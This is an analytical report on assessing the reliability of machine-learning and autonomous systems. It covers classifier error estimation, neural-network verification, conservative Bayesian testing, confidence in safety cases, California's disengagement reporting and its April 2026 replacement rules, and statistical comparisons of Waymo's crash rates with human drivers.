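In the Siemens example, weighting by use gives an estimate almost two-thirds higher than an unweighted average does, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also most common.

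The weighted estimates are lower than the test errors by a factor of almost four for the Siemens data and almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, but that explanation seems incomplete, because the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same probability if the test data represent actual use. The treatment of empty cells may be part of the reason. The classifier's own vote decides the correct label for an empty cell, so if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the cell appears to have no errors. This effect would be larger for sparser data, which matches the results. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest that people could label the doubtful cells.

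The confidence bound is also somewhat doubtful. For the Siemens data, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The paper gives the variance as 0.000004, but its formula would then give a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. In either case, the bound doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

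Real images have far too many dimensions for this version of the method. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in two would create about 10²³⁶ regions. The version for images uses a neural network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, estimates from those numbers how common the picture is, and checks a random sample of regions around real pictures.

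### An underwater vehicle and a wheeled robot

Dong and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. Its classifier had to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. If the classifier mislabels an object, the vehicle may plan a bad path and come too close to what it is inspecting. The researchers modelled this chain of events with a fault tree like those used in aviation, so that they could derive a limit on misclassification from a limit on dangerous approaches.

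But they started without a limit on dangerous approaches. They suggested basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but noted that these data may be lacking and urged the industry to collect them. The method can produce a measurement for the classifier, but there is no acceptance criterion to compare it with.

The method did help to compare two ways of training the classifier. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, reduced the underwater classifier's estimated error probability, even though its average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers also tried it on a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. There the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They concluded that adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable if it lowers accuracy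 too much, which a developer who looked only at robustness could easily have missed.

The estimates cover only whether the software labels an object correctly, not whether it locates the object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it. Dong and colleagues think each of these functions could have its own reliability measure, but they did not develop any.

### What neural-network verification proves

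Verification tools for neural networks can prove that a classifier makes no mistakes within a small region of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task, in which the organisers supply a handwritten-digit classifier, one image, a small distance ε and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than ε, or find an altered image within that limit that gets a different label.

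The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all the permitted images at once. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case the bounds allow, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. It may run out of time, so a task can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

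A classifier is not 95% reliable just because a tool succeeds on 95 of 100 images. The regions around the other five images might each contain a single mislabelled image or be full of them, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish the two. The 100 images also may not reflect how often each kind of image occurs in use. Most of the images a camera takes will lie outside all 100 regions, since a change from sunshine to rain alters many pixels by much more than ε.

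A robust classifier may be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues give the example of one that answers "dog" to every image. It is useless but perfectly robust, because no change to an image will change its answer.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that robustness around individual inputs provides no evidence that a whole autonomous system is robust. They suspect that some vision software may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, because those properties are so hard to specify mathematically. They are more hopeful about verifying planning software.

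Proofs could still contribute to the weighted sum. If a proof covers 60% of a region, an assessor can cautiously assume that the classifier is wrong in the remaining 40%. This approach partly answers the workshop's question about how to combine different kinds of verification evidence, but it works poorly for images. A proven region half as wide as the full region in each of 784 dimensions covers only about one part in 10²³⁶ of the volume.

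The proofs also depend on details of computer arithmetic. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so the judges could in principle have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 rules prevent this, but a result very close to the limit may still depend on how a particular computer rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues say that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

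### Conservative Bayesian inference

Verification can give engineers some confidence before testing, even if it doesn't produce a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with evidence of failure-free operation.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins, which few engineers could justify. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only two statements from an assessor: the probability θ that the failure rate is already at or below an ambitious goal ε, and a minimum below which no vehicle's failure rate could fall. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

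If testing produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate only just above p, the highest acceptable rate. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Confidence rises with n because a long run without failures is more likely at the lower rate ε than at p.

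Zhao and colleagues used this to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013, and the goal was a rate 100 times lower.

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
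| None stated (the 3/T rule) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The 275 million figure comes from a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. By the formula above, an assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles of testing, and one who starts with 95% confidence needs none. The method therefore reduces the testing needed only for assessors who are already fairly optimistic.

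The prior therefore matters a great deal, and 90% confidence in a rate of one death per nine billion miles is hard to justify. That confidence could come from a simple backup that engineers can verify, as in the two-channel design for conventional software. Zhao and colleagues suggest a backup that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, but they admit that finding strong enough grounds for such confidence needs more research. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which builds the method into a model safety case, also finds that the method makes testing feasible only if prior confidence is already fairly high.

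The method is more practical for less demanding targets. Suppose a farm vehicle is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 miles, and its developers are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. The formula then requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the 3/T rule.

Even one death changes the calculation considerably. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while one who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs only 1.15 billion. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect. A death in such a car would be nearly impossible, so one that happens is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

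Software updates and new cities raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than the original version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the original met the goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. The extra testing makes the method awkward for cars whose software changes often.

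These calculations assume that failures in different miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption and finds that consecutive failures require more subsequent testing than the same number of failures spread out.

The same approach may explain how regulators can reasonably approve airliners that nobody could test for a billion hours. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the rigour of aviation software development justifies high confidence that a program contains no critical faults. If that confidence is 95%, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Regulators also don't need assurance for an aircraft's whole service life at the start. About 10,000 hours of testing might cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, and their operating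 record would then support longer use.

The rigour levels in DO-178C could therefore plausibly serve as grounds for prior confidence when estimating reliability, although someone still has to judge how much confidence they justify. This approach is harder to apply to machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* points out that nobody can expect a driverless car's software to be free of faults, so the assessor has to begin with a claim about how rare its failures are.

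### Confidence in a whole safety case

A classifier's error rate is only one part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the safety case that Dong and colleagues outline, engineers must also show that they have identified the hazards and that the fault tree is adequate. An assessor deciding whether to approve the system might want a single probability that the whole argument is right.

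The simplest approach is to multiply the probabilities of the claims. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims and the assessor is 99% confident in each, confidence in the whole argument is 82%. With 100 claims it is 37%. A detailed argument can therefore score worse than a vague one only because it states more of its claims.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate techniques. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, published as a NASA report in 2016 and in the journal *Safety Science* in 2017. Five use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the probabilities of the claims that support it. Six use theories that distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence, and one takes a weighted average.

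Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's published example where they could, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three cannot be counted as passing, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

One common fault was that a technique could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. For example, if an assessor is fully confident that engineers have dealt with 20 hazards but has no confidence that they have dealt with a twenty-first, a plain average still gives 95%. Some results also depended on how broadly the analyst defined each hazard. If the analyst grouped those 20 hazards into four, the average would fall to 80%, although the system had not changed.

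Only two of the techniques had any empirical support, and it was weak. For one technique, researchers had 31 master's students rate parts of arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results typically differed from the students' ratings by about one point, and the students' own repeated ratings varied almost as much. The researchers also calibrated and tested the technique on the same data. For the other technique, researchers asked 21 safety experts whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but they had only watched a presentation about it.

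Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system. This seems right, although their counterexamples do not show that the techniques are worse than unaided judgement. They acknowledged that a flawed technique might still do better on average, but said that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this.

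Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have offered the most sustained reply. Their approach, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), bases confidence largely on how many serious objections the developers have considered and dealt with. By 2024, they wanted assessors to examine a safety case's logic, probabilities, possible objections and remaining risks. The case passes if no credible new information would change the decision. Slides from Bloomfield's company, NCC Group (2024), say the probabilities are there to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for the approach, says confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

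Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless continued to work on how to calculate confidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they stopped recommending two of their earlier rules for general use: multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts. Both rules gave very low confidence in the final claim and largely ignored the structure of the argument.

Their new method takes account of why an argument has several parts. Suppose testing and code analysis each give 90% confidence that a program lacks a certain fault. Multiplying these figures gives 81%, which is too low because a second check shouldn't reduce confidence. If the two checks are alternative ways to support the same claim, confidence should be at least 90%, and it rises to 99% if they miss faults independently.

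Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method, partly because assessors check the argument's logic before they calculate anything and so should already have rejected a case that ignores a hazard. This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it doesn't replace the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the number a smaller role, describing it as a subjective judgement that can help people compare arguments or decide where more evidence would be worth the cost.

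*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. It found that small doubts about individual pieces of evidence can add up to a large doubt about the whole case, and that the results may be more useful for comparing cases than as absolute levels of confidence.

Researchers are still developing techniques of the kind that Graydon and Holloway criticised. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising confidence while a system is operating. It uses subjective logic, which divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Some of the techniques that failed the NASA test also used this logic. If operators recorded the revisions to confidence and any later failures, researchers could at last check whether systems with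 high confidence scores fail less often.

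## California's disengagement reports

Most of the methods above need internal data from the company that built the system, and California obtained some of that data by law. From 2014 until April 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report each "disengagement", which is roughly when the automation shuts off or the safety driver takes over. Journalists used the reports to rank companies, although the regulator warned against it. The regulator has replaced disengagements with several narrower measures.

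### The definition and the league table

A 2012 law allowed testing with a safety driver, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) launched its testing programme in September 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to switch off the automation and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". In a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

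Once a year, each company reported its monthly miles in autonomous mode and the date, place and cause of each disengagement. According to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023), test cars covered 3.7 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018. In the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025, they covered more than 9 million.

The obvious way to summarize a report is by miles per disengagement, the distance driven in autonomous mode divided by the number of disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) gives rates for the two years to November 2019. Waymo (Google's sister company) and Cruise (then backed by General Motors) each had about one disengagement every 10,000 miles. Pony.ai had one every 5,000 miles and Zoox one every 1,700.

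Figures like these became an unofficial ranking of companies. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019), for example, is a news story about Apple's first report. The ranking was published before the reports because a blogger had seen some of the data when it appeared briefly on the DMV's website.

The DMV repeatedly discouraged using the reports to compare companies. It warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), its announcement of the last annual set, that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo and Cruise also rejected the measure. Waymo said that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do, and Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that they show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Both companies ranked near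 the top of the table, so poor scores do not explain their objections.

The later histories of Waymo and Cruise support the objection, though only weakly. The two companies had about the same disengagement rate in 2018 and 2019. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path, and Cruise lost its permits to operate without a driver. By September 2025, Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California. Both companies' software changed substantially in between, so nobody should expect the old rates to have predicted these outcomes, but readers of the rankings often treated the rates as predictive.

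### Why the scores were not comparable

Companies had to decide for themselves when safe operation "required" a takeover. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* observes that some companies might report an event while others left out a nearly identical one. Waymo used a second definition in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which counts every time the automation disengaged and notes that California's definition is narrower. The DMV later described its old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, although the legal text was much narrower. Given that discrepancy, companies could reasonably disagree about what to report.

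The measure also made cautious companies look worse. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads with identical software, and each meets 100 situations that are difficult for the software. Without intervention, the software would get through 96 of them and crash in the other four. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, so they take over all 100 times and never crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely. They take over ten times, preventing three of the crashes but reacting too late to prevent the fourth.

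| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 10 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The more cautious company scores ten times worse, although its software is the same and its testing is safer. It could raise its score to 25,000 miles per disengagement without changing how it drives, by replaying its takeovers in simulation and reporting only the four that prevented a crash. The old definition arguably allowed this, since safe operation had not strictly required the other 96. Such replays were practical, as Waymo showed in a 2020 paper on its own safety record, which used them to estimate which takeovers had prevented a collision.

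Companies also chose their own routes, and an easier route improves the score, just as excluding snow did for the grocery robot. Consumer Watchdog notes that some companies relied more on simulation than others, and that engineers sometimes disengaged their systems on purpose to check them. The law firm Fenwick quotes the objection that a company might test new, faulty software in California while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, which did not collect these reports.

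The reports also left out commercial driving in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, just over half of them with passengers. Waymo did not have to include miles driven under its commercial permit in its disengagement reports, so the reports covered a smaller share of its driving as its service grew.

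### The case for counting disengagements

The reports were still useful. They cost little to produce, the DMV published them, and it could easily check whether a company had filed. In the 2022–23 round, the DMV moved to suspend one company that had not filed. FenderBender (2020), summarising an article in The Verge, says the reports could feel like "the only scrap of transparency" most people got about the industry's progress.

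The reports also provided data early. In 2019, Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California with one disengagement per 13,219 miles, which implies about 110 disengagements. Allowing only for chance, the underlying figure is between about 11,000 and 16,000 miles per disengagement. At the human death rate that Zhao and colleagues used, the same distance would produce about 0.016 deaths, far too few to estimate a death rate.

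Small fleets were harder to assess. By the 3/T rule, a company that drives 5,000 miles without a disengagement can claim only that it averages at least 1,700 miles between disengagements, even though it would have a perfect score in a league table.

The reports were probably most useful for following one company over time, since a company's routes and instructions to drivers are likely to vary less from year to year than between companies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the leading manufacturer's rate as 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 and 76 in 2019. The 2019 figure matches Waymo's. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose by 134% in 2019 while its test mileage almost doubled, so it must have had fewer disengagements in total.

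Studies of the reports only partly support this use. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a survey which found that automatic disengagements, those the software starts, tend to fall as a company gains experience, while the rate of manual ones remains high. The paper attributes the manual ones to drivers' continuing lack of trust in the technology. The rate may also stay high because companies move on to harder roads as their software improves. Either way, a total that combines both types can hide improvement in the software.

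The number of automatic disengagements also depends on the threshold that triggers them, which *Safety Case Templates* notes may change. A company could therefore lower its count by making the software slower to hand over control, which might make the car more dangerous.

Some of the statistical findings are less informative than they seem. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews studies that found that cumulative disengagements rise with cumulative mileage. This is almost inevitable, because neither total can fall. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Dixit and colleagues, which found that months with more automatic disengagements also had more manual ones, possibly just because the cars drove more in those months.

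*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* also cites a finding of one accident per 178 disengagements. Disengagements therefore rarely end in a crash, but the ratio doesn't measure how safe the cars are, because it depends on how readily drivers intervene. In the example above, Company A has 100 disengagements and no crashes, while Company B has ten disengagements and one crash.

The DMV set no standard categories for the causes of disengagements, so each research team devised its own. One analysis of the 2017–2021 reports found the descriptions repetitive and often not detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened. Even so, *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes the reports in a public collection of reliability data and treats the disengagement rate as a measure of the reliability of a car's AI. That is reasonable only if drivers'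 willingness to take over stays constant, which readers cannot determine from the reports.

### The rules of April 2026

A 2024 draft bill in the California Legislature would have extended disengagement reports to commercial services. The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included the reports, but the department removed them in a revision that December, Trucking Dive reported.

The DMV states in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, because many occur for routine or discretionary reasons. Companies had made the same argument. They had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and suggested one of the main replacements, a count of system failures. The argument is sound, but the companies also had an interest in a measure that requires them to report fewer events.

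The DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The details below come mainly from *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the testing rules.

| New measure | What counts | When companies report it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that keeps the automation from driving reliably | Monthly |
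| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Monthly |
| Hard braking | In autonomous mode, the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer observes an alleged traffic violation | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

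Companies also report their miles every month and send the DMV the crash reports they already file with the federal government. According to the State Assembly's paper, the new reports cover commercial services as well as testing, except for hard-braking reports, which apply only to testing. The lack of reporting on commercial services was one of the largest gaps in the old system.

The rules took effect on the day of the announcement, according to a notice from TÜV Rheinland, a certification company. Police could issue notices of noncompliance from 1 July 2026. The duty to report system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles began on 26 August, 120 days after the rules took effect.

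Companies must also complete a minimum test mileage at each phase and submit a safety case. The testing rules set the mileage for the first phase, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets it for the second.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Miles without a driver, before driverless commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
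| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy goods (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Makers of heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase outside California if they supply the same data. A company that wants to extend its driverless permit, for example to new areas or higher speeds, needs another 25,000 miles for light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy ones.

These distances are too short to demonstrate much reliability. By the 3/T rule, 50,000 miles without a system failure would show only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. The mileage rules don't require those miles to be failure-free, and they set no maximum failure rate. The DMV must be satisfied that a commercial service poses no "unreasonable risk", but Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the rules don't define this term. The required mileage is therefore a minimum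 amount of experience, and acceptance still depends on the DMV's judgement.

### Old faults in the new measures

The number of reported system failures still depends on human decisions. A malfunction counts only if it leads to a takeover, so a company whose drivers react to every malfunction will report more failures than one whose drivers wait to see whether the car recovers. Companies also have to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car with no apparent fault chooses a dangerous gap in traffic and the driver intervenes, one company might report a system failure and another might not. The old definition clearly covered that takeover, so the new one may miss some of the most important events.

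The DMV did fix two problems. Companies must report a system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, which rules out the trick that would have raised Company A's score to 25,000. They must also choose causes from set categories, such as software, hardware, weather and other road users.

Immobilisations affect people outside the car, and the old measure largely left out such effects. Each report must give the length of the stop and state whether the car blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, welcomed these kinds of details in its comments on the draft. But the definition may leave out many disruptive stops, because a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself would not count as immobilised. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or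 more during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but eventually completed their trips.

Police officers issue notices of noncompliance, so companies have less control over the count. However, the count will depend on where officers patrol and how willing they are to write a notice. After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to forward the notice, and the rules set no specific penalty for receiving one.

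Hard braking is the most objective of the new measures, because sensors can record it without anyone judging whether it was necessary. That does not establish that it predicts crashes. The measure could again penalise caution, since braking sharply for a child near the kerb adds to a car's count, while carrying on does not. A developer could also reduce the count by limiting braking to just under 5 m/s², whether or not that is safer.

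Companies still choose their own roads, and the new data only partly account for this. Companies must give coordinates for every system failure, immobilisation and hard-braking event, but they report their miles only as totals for each vehicle and permit. Analysts can therefore see that a company's failures cluster in a city centre, but not how far its cars drove there. Companies also report hard braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but report miles from all roads. A company that tests mostly on slow streets will therefore appear to have very few hard-braking events per mile.

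## Robotaxi crash rates compared with human drivers

Crashes matter more to the public than disengagements, but serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The evidence is now strong for injuries but still inconclusive for deaths.

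### How many miles are enough

The 275 million miles follow from the 3/T rule and apply only to cars that never kill anyone, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that sometimes do.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
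| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the cars are really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than human drivers', detecting that difference would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo covered almost that distance by carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reports a current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, at which it would have passed 275 million in early July. These miles come from a service that was already open to the public, so they don't refute the conclusion.

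*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from a different formula, but it matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, the formula behind the last row gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a car with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its current pace.

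### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a 27-year-old man, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car.

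Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It groups them with serious-injury crashes and reports 55 fewer crashes in that category than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The number of fatal crashes is therefore probably between one and three, although Waymo leaves a crash out of the category until it has the police report.

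One death raises the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation from 275 million miles to about 435 million. But their human rate is not quite comparable with a fleet's record, because it counts deaths, while the record counts the crashes each of the fleet's cars was in. A two-car crash that kills one person is one death but two crash involvements.

A better figure comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It found that human drivers in four areas where Waymo operates were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

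If Waymo's cars were in only one fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. With two crashes the bound is 2.3, and with three it is 2.9, both above the human rate. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on the number of fatal crashes, which Waymo hasn't published. The human rate is also rough, and probably too high for this comparison, because it includes motorcycles, which have far more fatal crashes per mile than cars.

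Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to establish a difference in deaths compared with human drivers. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the crashes all come from one suburb.

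### From crash reports to a percentage

There is enough injury data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but early comparisons gave very different results. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* mentions a 2018 study that found automated cars 15 to 4,000 times worse. That study compared 42 crash reports from California, where companies had to report damage of any amount, with national data on human drivers. Waymo's researchers have since developed a more careful method.

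Researchers first choose a crash outcome that appears in both sets of records. Under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), companies had to report almost any contact until the agency raised the threshold in June 2025. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely report such minor crashes to the police, so the researchers count only crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag, or seriously injured or killed someone. They include injuries to people outside the car and count crashes regardless of fault. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 injury crashes.

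Robotaxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles they drove with nobody at the wheel. The comparable rate for human drivers counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first figure would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

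The human benchmark estimates how often people crash in comparable driving. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, derives Waymo's benchmark from police reports. Waymo limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Dividing the reported human rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by almost half. The human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes are not corrected because there is no good estimate of how many go unreported. Some probably do, so these rates are probably too low, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

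The researchers then adjust for place, because crashes are more common in dense districts. They divide each city into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This can change the benchmark considerably. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a San Francisco robotaxi service that tested in areas with a below-average human crash rate. After its commercial launch, it drove in areas where the rate was over 30% above the county's. The method can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

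These steps give a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, which shows how much the result could vary by chance. With 183 crashes, and treating the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 74%, which is outside that interval, so uncertainty about the benchmark now matters more than chance.

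### Results by severity and crash type

Waymo's figures through June 2026 show large reductions at every severity. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
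| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | about 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered only 7.14 million miles. By January 2025 the total had reached 56.7 million, enough to analyze eleven types of crash separately. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also by Kusano's group at Waymo, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and no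 type was significantly more common.

The pattern has held with almost five times the mileage. These are the main types of injury crash through June 2026:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
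| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

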